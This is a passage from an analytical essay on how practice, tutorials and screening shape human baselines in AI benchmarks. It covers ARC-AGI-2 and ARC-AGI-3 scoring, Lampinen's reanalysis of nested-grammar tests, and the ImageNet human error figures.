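In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested people in person on the second version of ARC. Participants filled in a short survey, took a tutorial on the controls and worked on puzzles for up to 90 minutes. The 407 participants attended 515 sessions, so 108 sessions, about a fifth, were return visits. Returning participants had far more practice than the tutorial provided, but the published averages do not separate them from newcomers.

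Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, counting any grid they looked at for more than five seconds as attempted. This figure includes candidate puzzles that were left out of the benchmark. A puzzle was kept only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two tries. The success rate on the final puzzles was 66%. The rate rose because hard puzzles were dropped, so the increase is not evidence that people improved.

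The leaderboard gives people a score of 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that the average person solved at most 53% of the puzzles used to rank AI systems. The post divides the average number of people who solved each puzzle, about 4.8, by the nine or ten who reportedly tried it. Chollet and colleagues give a wider range of two to ten people per puzzle, so the true average could be higher. The post also points out that people earned $5 per solved puzzle in a fixed amount of time, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones. (In the next version, *ARC-AGI-3*, people got no task-specific instructions and one attempt at each game.)

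### No practice at all

*RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states that participants had no practice trials or additional instruction before the test. In each task, the player turns a solid object on the screen until its outline overlaps a target shape by at least 90%. The player can choose from 24 turns, in six directions and four sizes. People chose turns with buttons and models wrote them as text, but both received the same images and the same record of earlier moves.

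Twenty undergraduates did 20 tasks each and succeeded every time, while the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 17% of the tasks. More practice could not have raised the students' success rate. They could learn the controls during a scored task, because they saw the result of every turn and had up to 48 decisions to reach the target.

Practice might still have made the students more efficient. They needed 16.2 turns on average, while a program that knew the object's true orientation and always chose the turn that brought it closest to the target needed 8.3. If RoTA-Bench ranked players by the number of turns, the lack of practice would matter much more.

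*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each person two practice items and then a single scored question about a sentence. This prevented people from learning or tiring during the scored part, but the researchers needed a new participant for each of the 5,380 answers.

### Tutorials, checks and mixed questions

Many studies combine a tutorial with a test of whether people understood it. *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which the player works out the meaning of invented words from six labelled pictures. Participants completed a step-by-step tutorial and a test of their understanding, then answered ten scored questions for a task. Two further questions checked attention by repeating one of the six labelled pictures. The researchers discarded 52 of 271 responses because of these checks, so the average describes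 people who had clearly grasped the task. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning, people who failed the check after the tutorial could not take the test and received no pay.

People can answer many scored questions in a test and still get little practice at any one kind. In *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening skills, each person answered 100 questions in random order, but the questions covered 32 abilities, so a typical participant saw only about three of each kind. In *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people answered 28 scored questions, with at most three of any kind. By contrast, the 30 adults in *StateSight* (2026) answered 20 questions on each of three spatial tasks, which gave them more chance to improve at each one. They reported that they had not seen the tasks before.

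Sophon required participants to have at least ten earlier submissions to online studies on the recruitment platform and an approval rate of at least 95%. They may have been new to the puzzles, but they were used to following instructions on a screen.

In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), 30 volunteers received the same instructions as the models, except for the part about how to format an answer. They could change earlier answers before submitting, so someone who understood the task only at the tenth question could correct the first nine. This reduces the disadvantage of starting without practice, but it means the submitted answers don't show how much people learned along the way.

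### The protocols side by side

The table also includes an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which 33 people answered questions about images by choosing from the benchmarks' original answer options.

| Human baseline | Practice and feedback | Checks | Scored items per person | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (Nangia and Bowman) | 20 examples per task, answers available | 65% correct in practice | Varied; workers shared up to 500 per task | 87.1, by majority vote |
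| SuperGLUE, six tasks (*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*) | 30 examples per task | At or above the median in practice | Varied; workers shared 100 per task | One score per task, by majority vote |
| *CLUE* | 30 to 50 examples per task, answers compared and discussed | People continued until confident | 100 per task | Mostly 80s and 90s, by majority vote |
| H-ARC (LeGris and colleagues) | Animated instructions, one puzzle they had to solve | Quiz with unlimited attempts | 5 for most | 64.2% on the evaluation set, three attempts |
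| ConceptARC (Moskvichev and colleagues) | Two very easy puzzles, unlimited attempts | Three easy puzzles during the test | 12 for most | 83% to 97% by concept, three attempts |
| MEWL (Jiang and colleagues) | Step-by-step tutorial | Comprehension test, two attention checks | 10 per task | 73.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet and colleagues) | Tutorial on the controls | None described | About 33 test grids on average | 62% of attempted grids |
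| 75 ARC puzzles, online (Ahn and colleagues) | None described | More than ten puzzles solved | Up to 75 | 80.1%, three attempts |
| Image questions (Kang and colleagues) | 16 practice trials | One person excluded for clicking through | 192 | 57.8% with the question shown first and no time limit |
| RoTA-Bench (Ma and colleagues) | None | None described | 20 | 100% |

The last column does not show whether practice helps, because the studies differed in more than practice. The students who scored 100% with no practice were turning objects, while the workers who scored 87.1 after 20 examples per task were judging sentences. Even the ARC studies used different puzzles, and several counted a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts was right. None of the studies randomly assigned people to different amounts of practice, so the effect of each warm-up on scores is unknown.

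The table shows that the amount of practice differed by type of benchmark. In the three language benchmarks, people practised on 20 to 50 examples of the task itself. In the puzzle studies, they had at most a tutorial and one or two easy puzzles, which mainly teach the controls and the answer format. Much of what puzzle solvers learn about the rules must therefore come from the scored items, which range in number from five to 75.

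Studies also often combine practice with screening. Several removed people who did badly in practice, failed easy items or solved too few puzzles, so the reported scores reflect who remained as well as what they had learned.

### How well studies report their protocols

Most of the studies above describe their procedures in unusual detail. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader sample of 115 published human baselines, using a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting them. The checklist draws on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation.

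In a plain-language summary, Wei and colleagues write that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, or gave people and models effectively different tasks. Unequal preparation can make the tasks different even when the questions are identical.

Kang and colleagues counted specific omissions in 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images:

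- 52 had no human baseline.
- 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken part.
- One stated a time limit for its human participants.
- One gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues' audit recorded how studies recruited people and presented images but had no separate entry for practice, so it does not show how many studies offered any. They caution that missing details do not prove a study was careless.

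Missing details make a score hard to check. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested people on a sample of 96 of its questions, even those who saw the question first and had unlimited time got 60.6% right, with two options to choose from. Their participants could not zoom in, which may explain much of the gap. Differences in practice could also contribute, and readers can only rule that out if both studies state what practice people had. If a report doesn't mention practice, readers can't tell whether people had none or the researchers didn't report it.

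## What does ARC-AGI-3's first-attempt baseline measure?

ARC-AGI-3 gave people no practice before the scored games because it was meant to measure how efficiently they learn an unfamiliar game. A practice round would have let them do some of that learning before their moves were counted. The human baseline therefore uses first-run scores, which come from a person's first and only attempt at a game.

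### The case for testing without practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, great skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough experience can produce it. Someone who has played 5,000 games of chess will probably beat someone who has played 50, even if the less experienced player learns faster. To compare how efficiently the two learn, a researcher has to know how much experience each needed to reach the same level.

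Practice before the test hides differences in how quickly players learn. Suppose a player needs 12 moves to find out how a level works and 8 more to finish it. After practising the level, the player needs only the 8 moves, but so does a slower learner who practised for longer.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) calls the moves that probe a game's rules "exploration" and the moves that carry out a strategy "execution". Both count towards the score. ARC Prize uses only a player's first run, because persistent players of the preview games eventually found the shortest route through each level. By then their move counts no longer showed how quickly they had learned.

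Exploration can take many actions. StochasticGoose, the program that won a competition on the preview games, clicked nearly 350 times without effect in a game called vc33 before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The game's first level takes fewer than five moves. A score based only on completed levels would not have counted those extra clicks.

This argument applies to learning a game's rules, but less clearly to learning its controls. Many users of the preview were unsure which actions a game allowed, so ARC Prize decided to display the available actions and add an undo button. Although it wanted to measure learning, it treated some of the newcomers' confusion as noise and removed it by improving the interface rather than by offering practice.

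### Games without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game ls20, the player has to take a symbol across a map and transform it on the way to match another object. Players have to discover this aim for themselves.

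An easy first level takes the place of a tutorial. It introduces the basics of interacting with the game, and some first levels are so easy that random moves occasionally solve them. In ls20, the chance of this is 1 in 355. Unlike a practice item, the first level counts towards the score, but less than any other level.

ARC Prize's April 2026 post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which show that some people failed at early levels. Three of the 10 people who tried the game ka59 did not finish a single level. In another game, two of 11 people could not get past the second level, but most of those who did went on to solve the whole game. ARC Prize attributes this to a steep start rather than the game's overall difficulty.

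A short practice game might have helped the people who failed. Whether they should have been given one depends on why they failed, which is not clear from a record of their moves. Their failure is a valid result on Chollet's definition if they could not work out the rules, but it is weak evidence of how well they learn rules if they never realised that they could click on the grid.

The designers also tried to make every game different, which limits what players can carry over from one to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* says they checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, in which case the games were probably too similar. However, all the games share the same kind of screen and small set of controls.

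### The human study

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game. They could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants earned at least $115 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

People and models received the same short prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Participants also knew which actions were available, but nobody mentioned AI or ARC Prize to them.

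*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The post from April gives 458, and neither document explains the difference. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, so only one of the figures may include those people, but this is a guess.

The number of games per person is also uncertain. ARC Prize puts it at about nine per session, but 2,893 attempts by 486 people is about six each. Part of the gap may be because plays of 30 moves or fewer don't count as attempts.

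### New to each game, but not to the format

Participants were new to the format only in their first game. By the second, they knew how the screen worked, that nobody would explain the goal, and that later levels would build on earlier ones. By the ninth, they had spent more than an hour on games of this kind. Even at the lower estimate of six attempts per person, at most one attempt in six was someone's first.

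The human baseline therefore mostly describes people who are new to a game but have already played several others in the same format. Testing this group makes sense if the aim is to measure how people learn a game's rules, but the phrase "first-run" can wrongly suggest that they had no practice.

Neither the paper nor the post compares people's first games with their later ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Ahn and colleagues found that people got no better at finding rules over up to 75 ARC puzzles, which suggests a small effect. But those puzzles did not require people to discover the goal or learn what the controls did, and experience with earlier games could help with both. If ARC Prize recorded the order in which people played the games, it could easily make this comparison without new participants.

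Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can keep notes within a game but apparently starts the next game without them, so it cannot benefit from practice across games as people can. It may, however, have already learned about the format in training.

### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to finish a level relative to a human reference. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty.

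ARC Prize sets the reference separately for each level. It ranks the people who finished the level by their number of moves and uses the middle person's count. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the reference is the third-best player's count whether four or five people finished.

The level score is then:

level score = min(1.15, (reference moves ÷ model's moves)²)

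The limit of 1.15 restricts how much a shortcut on one level can raise a model's whole score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this limit inconsistently. Its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of about 132%, but its text gives 115% as the highest score. The formula above follows the text because ARC Prize's current scoring documentation agrees with it. The choice rarely matters much, because no game can score more than 100% overall, so credit above 100% on one level can only make up for a weaker result on another.

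Suppose the reference for a level is 20 moves and a model takes 30. The model scores (20 ÷ 30)², or 44%. If it had worked out the rules in 10 fewer moves, it would have scored 100%. Its final plan could be equally good in both cases, with exploration accounting for the whole difference in score.

By the same arithmetic, the human players' experience affects a model's score. In the earlier example, a newcomer needed 12 moves to learn a level and 8 to finish it, while a practised player needed only the 8. If practised players set the reference, a model that finished in 20 moves would score 16% instead of 100%. Even if playing other games first lowered the reference by only 10%, a model's level score would fall by 19%, unless it stayed at the cap.

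Later levels carry more weight because they usually require players to combine what they have learned. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An unfinished level scores zero, so a model that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a model that took that many moves would earn only 4% for the level anyway. But the model then can't play the remaining levels, so one that learns slowly at first gets no credit for later levels it would have played well.

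### How many people can solve a game?

At launch, ARC Prize's headline claim was that people could solve 100% of the games, while leading models scored below 1%. The human figure follows from how the games were chosen and, as with ARC-AGI-2, is not an average success rate. ARC Prize normally had about ten people try each game, and it revised or dropped the game unless at least two of them finished every level.

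Success rates varied widely between games. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Across the 25 public games, the results in ARC Prize's post add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. ARC Prize made the private games harder, so the rate for those is probably lower. People might have solved more with extra time, though, and the $5 bonus gave them a reason to leave a hard game and try another.

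ARC Prize responds that it claims only that people can solve every game without training. It adds that typically five or more people did so for each game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games.

The claim about solvability is sound, but the headline compared the share of games that at least two people could finish with an average score for models based on squared efficiency. If ARC Prize had scored every participant as it scored the models, the human average would have been well below 100%, because many people left levels unfinished.

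The headline overstated the gap between people and models in March, but the average human score would still have been far above the models' scores. If everyone who solved a public game had taken twice the reference number of moves on every level, they would each have scored 25%. The average over all 342 plays would then have been more than 10%, even if the people who solved only some of the levels had scored zero.

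### Who sets the human reference?

At launch, the second-best player on each level set the reference. Critics objected that this compared models to unusually good players rather than typical ones. ARC Prize also found that luck could affect move counts. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice could make the lowest move count impossible, however well they played afterwards.

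ARC Prize then moved the reference to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. These changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. Models were still failing most levels, so an easier reference could not help them much.

The new reference still leaves out everyone who did not finish the level. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so the slower one sets its reference. On hard levels, the "median person" is the median of a small and probably quite able group. If experience with earlier games helps people finish, this group also contains a larger share of people who have that experience.

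The human baseline could also be too easy to beat, because most participants had little reason to limit their moves. They earned their bonus by solving games within a limited time, and the prompt did not ask them to use fewer moves. Trying a move is often quicker than working out what it will do. Some participants did restart a level to solve it more efficiently, but a model that thinks longer before each move could still use fewer moves than people without being better at learning from its moves.

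Squaring has also drawn criticism because it gives very low scores to models that succeed slowly. A model that finishes every level in three times the reference number of moves scores 11%. ARC Prize argues that a simple ratio would give half credit for taking twice as many moves, making it hard to tell near-human play from clearly worse play. Separating the two is a reasonable aim, but a reader who sees only a low total cannot tell whether the model finished levels slowly or failed to finish them.

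### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, its post on GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal's report on the 2026 competition.

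| Model | Date in 2026 | Official or standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2's 97.7% on the *Results* page probably comes from the Provider Adapter setup. The page does not list the setup used for each score, but its figures for the other three recent models match their known scores with that setup.

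The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup.

Chollet accepts general memory settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all of a provider's customers, but he ruled out software built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The 62.7% and 99.9% results are equally legitimate by this standard.

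ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra's moves with the human reference. At its highest reasoning effort, with the adapter, the model scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has inferred a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

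### Did the models learn the games on first contact?

These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize designed them to differ from the public games so that a model could not replay known solutions. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on each game's objects and rules as it played, and used them to plan. The model evidently learned a good deal during the games.

Software changes alone probably don't explain the improvement since March. At launch, a model's entire reply already carried over to its next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Scores without the adapter still rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

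Training on similar games may explain some of the rise, since developers could generate practice games much as they generate puzzles. A model trained on them would learn to test each control, look for matching shapes and expect every level to add something new. It would need fewer exploratory moves in a private game, even if it had never seen that game's rules. A low move count could therefore result from this kind of preparation or from a better general ability to learn.

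ARC Prize promises to discount the effect of such training on its official leaderboard only "to the extent possible". In its post on GPT-6 Astra, it does not discuss whether the model trained on similar games. OpenAI knew the format, since it had published its own analysis of the benchmark five weeks before the GPT-6 results. ARC Prize also acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because it has to send them to companies' servers to test their models.

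In the think-aloud study, Liu and colleagues found that AI agents understood 7% to 11% of mechanisms before triggering them, compared with 4% for people. Familiarity with similar games could explain this difference, but so could broad knowledge of video games or closer study of the screen. The agents also used special software to play public games, so they may have had more help than GPT-6 Astra did on the private ones.

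Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%) but far apart on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Skill at finding rules in still grids is evidently not enough to do well in the newer test's games. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 could come from training on similar games, general training in long tasks, or different test setups.

With open preparation, systems built for the competition have scored above 70%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card. Its agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files as they played. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but at least one version used a model trained further on recordings of earlier play. Frieder credits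 the result to many design and training choices, so the result does not show how much familiarity with the format contributed.

The March launch results probably came closest to showing how models perform when the format is new to them, although the preview games had been public since July 2025. People clearly did better than models at that point. By September, the leading model needed fewer moves than a typical successful player to learn and finish a new game. This is strong evidence that the model can learn new rules within a familiar format, but weaker evidence about Chollet's broader idea of intelligence, because the move count leaves out the prior experience of both the model and the people.

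ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal. Scores from its first weeks should be better evidence of how models handle an unfamiliar format, if ARC Prize does not release similar tasks long in advance.

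## Does equal practice change who wins?

Repeating a comparison with more equal preparation can show whether unequal preparation decided the result. Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), did this for a grammar test on which trained people had done better than language models that got no examples. Given two easy example sentences, a model made fewer errors than the people.

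### Choosing a verb in a nested sentence

The test uses sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous." The model gets the sentence up to "daughters" and has to choose between "interrupts" and "interrupt". The verb's subject is "boy", so the singular is correct, but the plural nouns on either side of "boy" make the plural an easy mistake.

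Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people on sentences like this in 2021. Participants began each session with 40 training trials and got feedback after every trial, including those in the main experiment. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues gave language models a similar task without examples or instructions, and the models did worse than chance on the hardest type of sentence. Lampinen considers both choices reasonable because each followed the conventions of its field, although 40 training trials is a lot even for psychology.

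Lampinen mainly tested Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. It answered 512 questions for each of eight sentence types, one for each combination of singular and plural across three nouns. In some runs, each question followed two correct example sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." In others, it followed eight, of which only one or two were as complex as the test sentences. None of the examples belonged to the hardest type or shared nouns or verbs with the test sentences.

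The table gives the percentage of errors. The last column shows how people did the first time they met a wrong inner verb in each type of sentence after training.

| The three nouns, in order | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular, singular | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| singular, singular, plural | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 32.7 |
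| singular, plural, plural | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| singular, plural, singular | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 27.3 |
| plural, plural, plural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| plural, plural, singular | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| plural, singular, singular | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 61.8 |
| plural, singular, plural | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 53.7 |

With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every type, even when Lampinen counted people's answers from the whole main experiment. With eight, its error rate was below 10% on seven types and 15.8% on the hardest. (A caption in the paper puts all eight below 10%, which does not match the detailed results.)

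Without examples, Chinchilla went wrong mainly when the correct verb was singular. It seems to have favoured the plural verb, which was a great help when the plural was right. Lampinen offers a rough account of how such a preference could matter more on hard sentences:

log-probability of a verb ≈ support from the kinds of text the sentence might belong to + fixed preference for that verb + noise

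Web text includes careless writing as well as careful writing, so a sentence given to a model trained on it could be either. Lampinen searched Chinchilla's web training data for similar sentences and read 50 of the matches. Of the 43 that were nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. When a sentence is hard and its source is uncertain, the first term is weak and the fixed preference can determine the answer. A few correct sentences make careful writing more likely, which strengthens the first term.

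### How people did before they had much practice

Lampinen also reanalysed the answers of the 55 people who had completed the original experiment. After training, 53.7% of them missed the wrong inner verb the first time one appeared in the hardest type of sentence. The training had included sentences of this type, but never with a wrong verb.

Each person encountered this error five times in the main experiment and tended to miss it less often as they went on. The trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), so it is unclear whether people were learning.

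Lampinen describes people's first results on the hardest sentences as not clearly better than chance. The comparison with chance needs care because people had to notice an error rather than choose between two verbs. Someone who assumed that most sentences were correct would miss well over half of the errors without guessing at random.

Averaged over the eight types, Chinchilla without examples made errors on 32% of sentences, and people missed 33% of errors on first encounter. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models seemed worse than people because of a few sentence types on which people did not do well at first either.

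### How far the grammar result holds

Lampinen evened out the preparation but left two other differences between the human and model tests. The people read Italian and the model read English, which marks verbs differently. People could also report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose the verb as soon as it reached that position.

The result also depends on the examples in the prompt. When Lampinen used two example sentences, only one of them nested, Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest type was about the same as people's. Its error rate also rose with a set of eight examples that happened to contain an uneven mix of singular and plural nouns. The model still generally did better than people, but on the hardest sentences it did not clearly do so with every prompt.

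A model with 7 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, made errors on 21.6% of the hardest sentences after eight examples, so the result did not depend on Chinchilla's size. When Lampinen added another layer of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest type rose to 38.7%, which was still lower than people's error rate on the hardest sentences without the extra layer.

Later models do much better on nested sentences. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, people and models answered questions about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People answered 32.3% correctly, while o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025, answered 98% correctly. People had two practice items, and the models had a few solved examples that avoided the difficult structures.

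Preparation was therefore fairly similar, but the conditions still favoured the models. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and could not look back. They had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. The models had access to the whole sentence, so memory probably explains much of the 66-point gap.

Models can also fail on nested sentences if the nesting is deep enough. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Accuracy fell as the levels increased, and the models relied more on plausibility than on grammar. For example, given a sentence in which a cat chased a dog, such a model might answer that the dog chased the cat. A win on sentences with two or three nouns therefore does not show that a model can handle nesting of every depth.

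### One person's training and the ImageNet yardstick

More practice can also raise the human baseline above a model's score. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its yearly competition programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers per photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Olga Russakovsky and colleagues compared two people with GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, on the photographs each person had labelled.

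| Person | Training images | Scored images | Person's error rate | GoogLeNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet by 1.7 percentage points, and the second lost to it by 6.2. Anyone who had tested only the second annotator would have concluded that GoogLeNet was clearly better.

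Two people are too few to show that training made the difference, since the first may have been better at the task or more patient. But training probably helped. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), one of the two main causes of human error was not knowing that the right category existed. Each photograph has one category, so 100 training images can cover at most 100 of the 1,000 categories, and 500 can cover at most half. People could look up the other categories in the labelling tool, which showed 13 example photographs for each, but only if they thought to look. The other main cause was difficulty telling similar things apart, such as the 120 breeds of dog, and a few hundred images would help less with that.

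The choice of person also affects when programs appear to have overtaken people. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result to beat the 5.1% figure, in February 2015, but GoogLeNet had already beaten the second annotator the year before. By 2017 the choice no longer mattered, because the winning program's error rate was 2.25%, well below either person's. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human". That figure comes from one person who had studied 500 images, though readers could easily take it for an average.

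Atari games raise the same problem. The professional tester whose scores were a reference in the study by Tsividis and colleagues had practised for two hours, and scores can change a lot in much less time. Tomer Ullman's Frostbite score more than doubled between his tenth and fifteenth minutes of play, so a program with 5,000 points would have beaten him at ten minutes and lost to him five minutes later. Record holders, who may have played one game for years, would set a far higher standard than either Ullman or the tester.

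### Performance and competence

If the winner depends on practice, researchers have to decide what the comparison is meant to show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance on a test and underlying competence. People who can follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" may get lost in a sentence with several more clauses. On Chomsky's view, they still know the grammar but run out of memory or attention.

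Firestone argues that researchers should remove such obstacles before concluding that someone lacks an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but this may only show poor control of their hands. Babies stared longer when psychologists showed them an object floating without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with similar experience, and he never mastered the grammar. Because he was taught much as a child would be, his failure was better evidence of a difference in language ability than a failure to speak would have been.

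Firestone recommends three ways to adjust comparisons between people and machines. Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Research on how much of a photograph is needed to recognise an object illustrates the third approach. People's accuracy fell sharply once the visible piece became too small, while image-recognition networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing the networks, the networks showed the same sharp fall. Researchers can tailor preparation to each side in the same way.

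Lampinen also discusses a weakness of this approach. If every failure can count as a problem of performance, no result could show that an ability is missing. Lampinen adds that researchers are often more generous to people than to models. They assume that people have perfect competence at grammar and hold models to that ideal, even though people make many errors on the same sentences.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by naming the suspected obstacle in advance and removing it. If a lack of examples was lowering a model's score, the score should rise when the model gets some. If the score stays low, that explanation has failed, and it is more likely that the model lacks the ability.

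### Are examples in a prompt a kind of practice?

Lampinen recommends giving models examples whenever human participants get examples or training trials. Participants in a laboratory know that they are in an experiment and that the researcher wants correct answers. A model trained only to continue web text is not given this information, so it might reasonably continue a question with a joke or a careless forum reply.

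This argument is strongest for models like Chinchilla. Today's chatbots have been further trained to follow instructions, so they are less likely to need examples to work out what the user wants. They may still need an example to learn an unusual answer format or an arbitrary convention, as people do.

A small experiment suggests that people can work out a task from examples even when the instructions are wrong. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave students 32 pairs of sentences. The hidden task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, but most students got an irrelevant or misleading instruction. Eight students found out after each answer whether it was right for the hidden task.

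One student had been asked whether the second sentence paraphrased the first. The student soon worked out from the feedback that a sentence did not have to cover all the details to count as correct, and began doing the hidden task. A student with the same instruction but no feedback kept looking for paraphrases. Of the students who were asked about grammar and got feedback, one eventually discovered the hidden task, while another remained confused and scored much lower.

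The pilot spread eight students over five instructions, so it can show that such things happen but not how often. Webson and colleagues concluded that tests with examples are probably better for measuring what a model can do. They also warned against ignoring results from tests without examples, because several studies had found that models were not sensitive enough to instructions.

The main objection to treating examples as practice is that a prompt may not work the way a lesson does. Lampinen replaced the nested examples with simpler sentences, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice", in which each verb directly follows its noun. Chinchilla still did much better than people on the hardest nested sentences. The simpler examples cannot have taught it to handle nesting, so it must have learned that from its training data. The examples probably served mainly to indicate that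 grammatical sentences should follow.

Instructions were a poor substitute. Telling Chinchilla that it was taking part in a language study and should use correct grammar made little difference. Introducing the sentences as examples from Noam Chomsky reduced its errors considerably, although it still did worse than chance on the hardest type. A person would learn far more about the task from the first prompt than from the second. Webson and colleagues also cite Min and colleagues, who found that models can do surprisingly well after seeing examples with wrong answers, which would mislead a person trying to learn the task.

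These findings suggest that examples in a prompt correspond to only part of what people get from practice. Like a tutorial puzzle, they can show what kind of answer the researcher wants. They correspond less well to 40 trials with feedback, in which people can notice their mistakes and change their method. Chinchilla's win is therefore good evidence that it could handle these sentences and that the test without examples hid this ability, but it is not evidence that a model learns grammar faster from two sentences than people do from 40 trials. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could reach the same level after reading only as much language as a person encounters.

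Giving a model examples does not always remove its disadvantage, either. Lampinen describes a study by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald that tested whether models can work out an object's properties from its category when the prompt also contains distracting information. A few examples raised accuracy, but the models remained less reliable than people. How much the examples helped depended on the model and on whether a simple shortcut led to the wrong answer.

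### Learning from one item to the next

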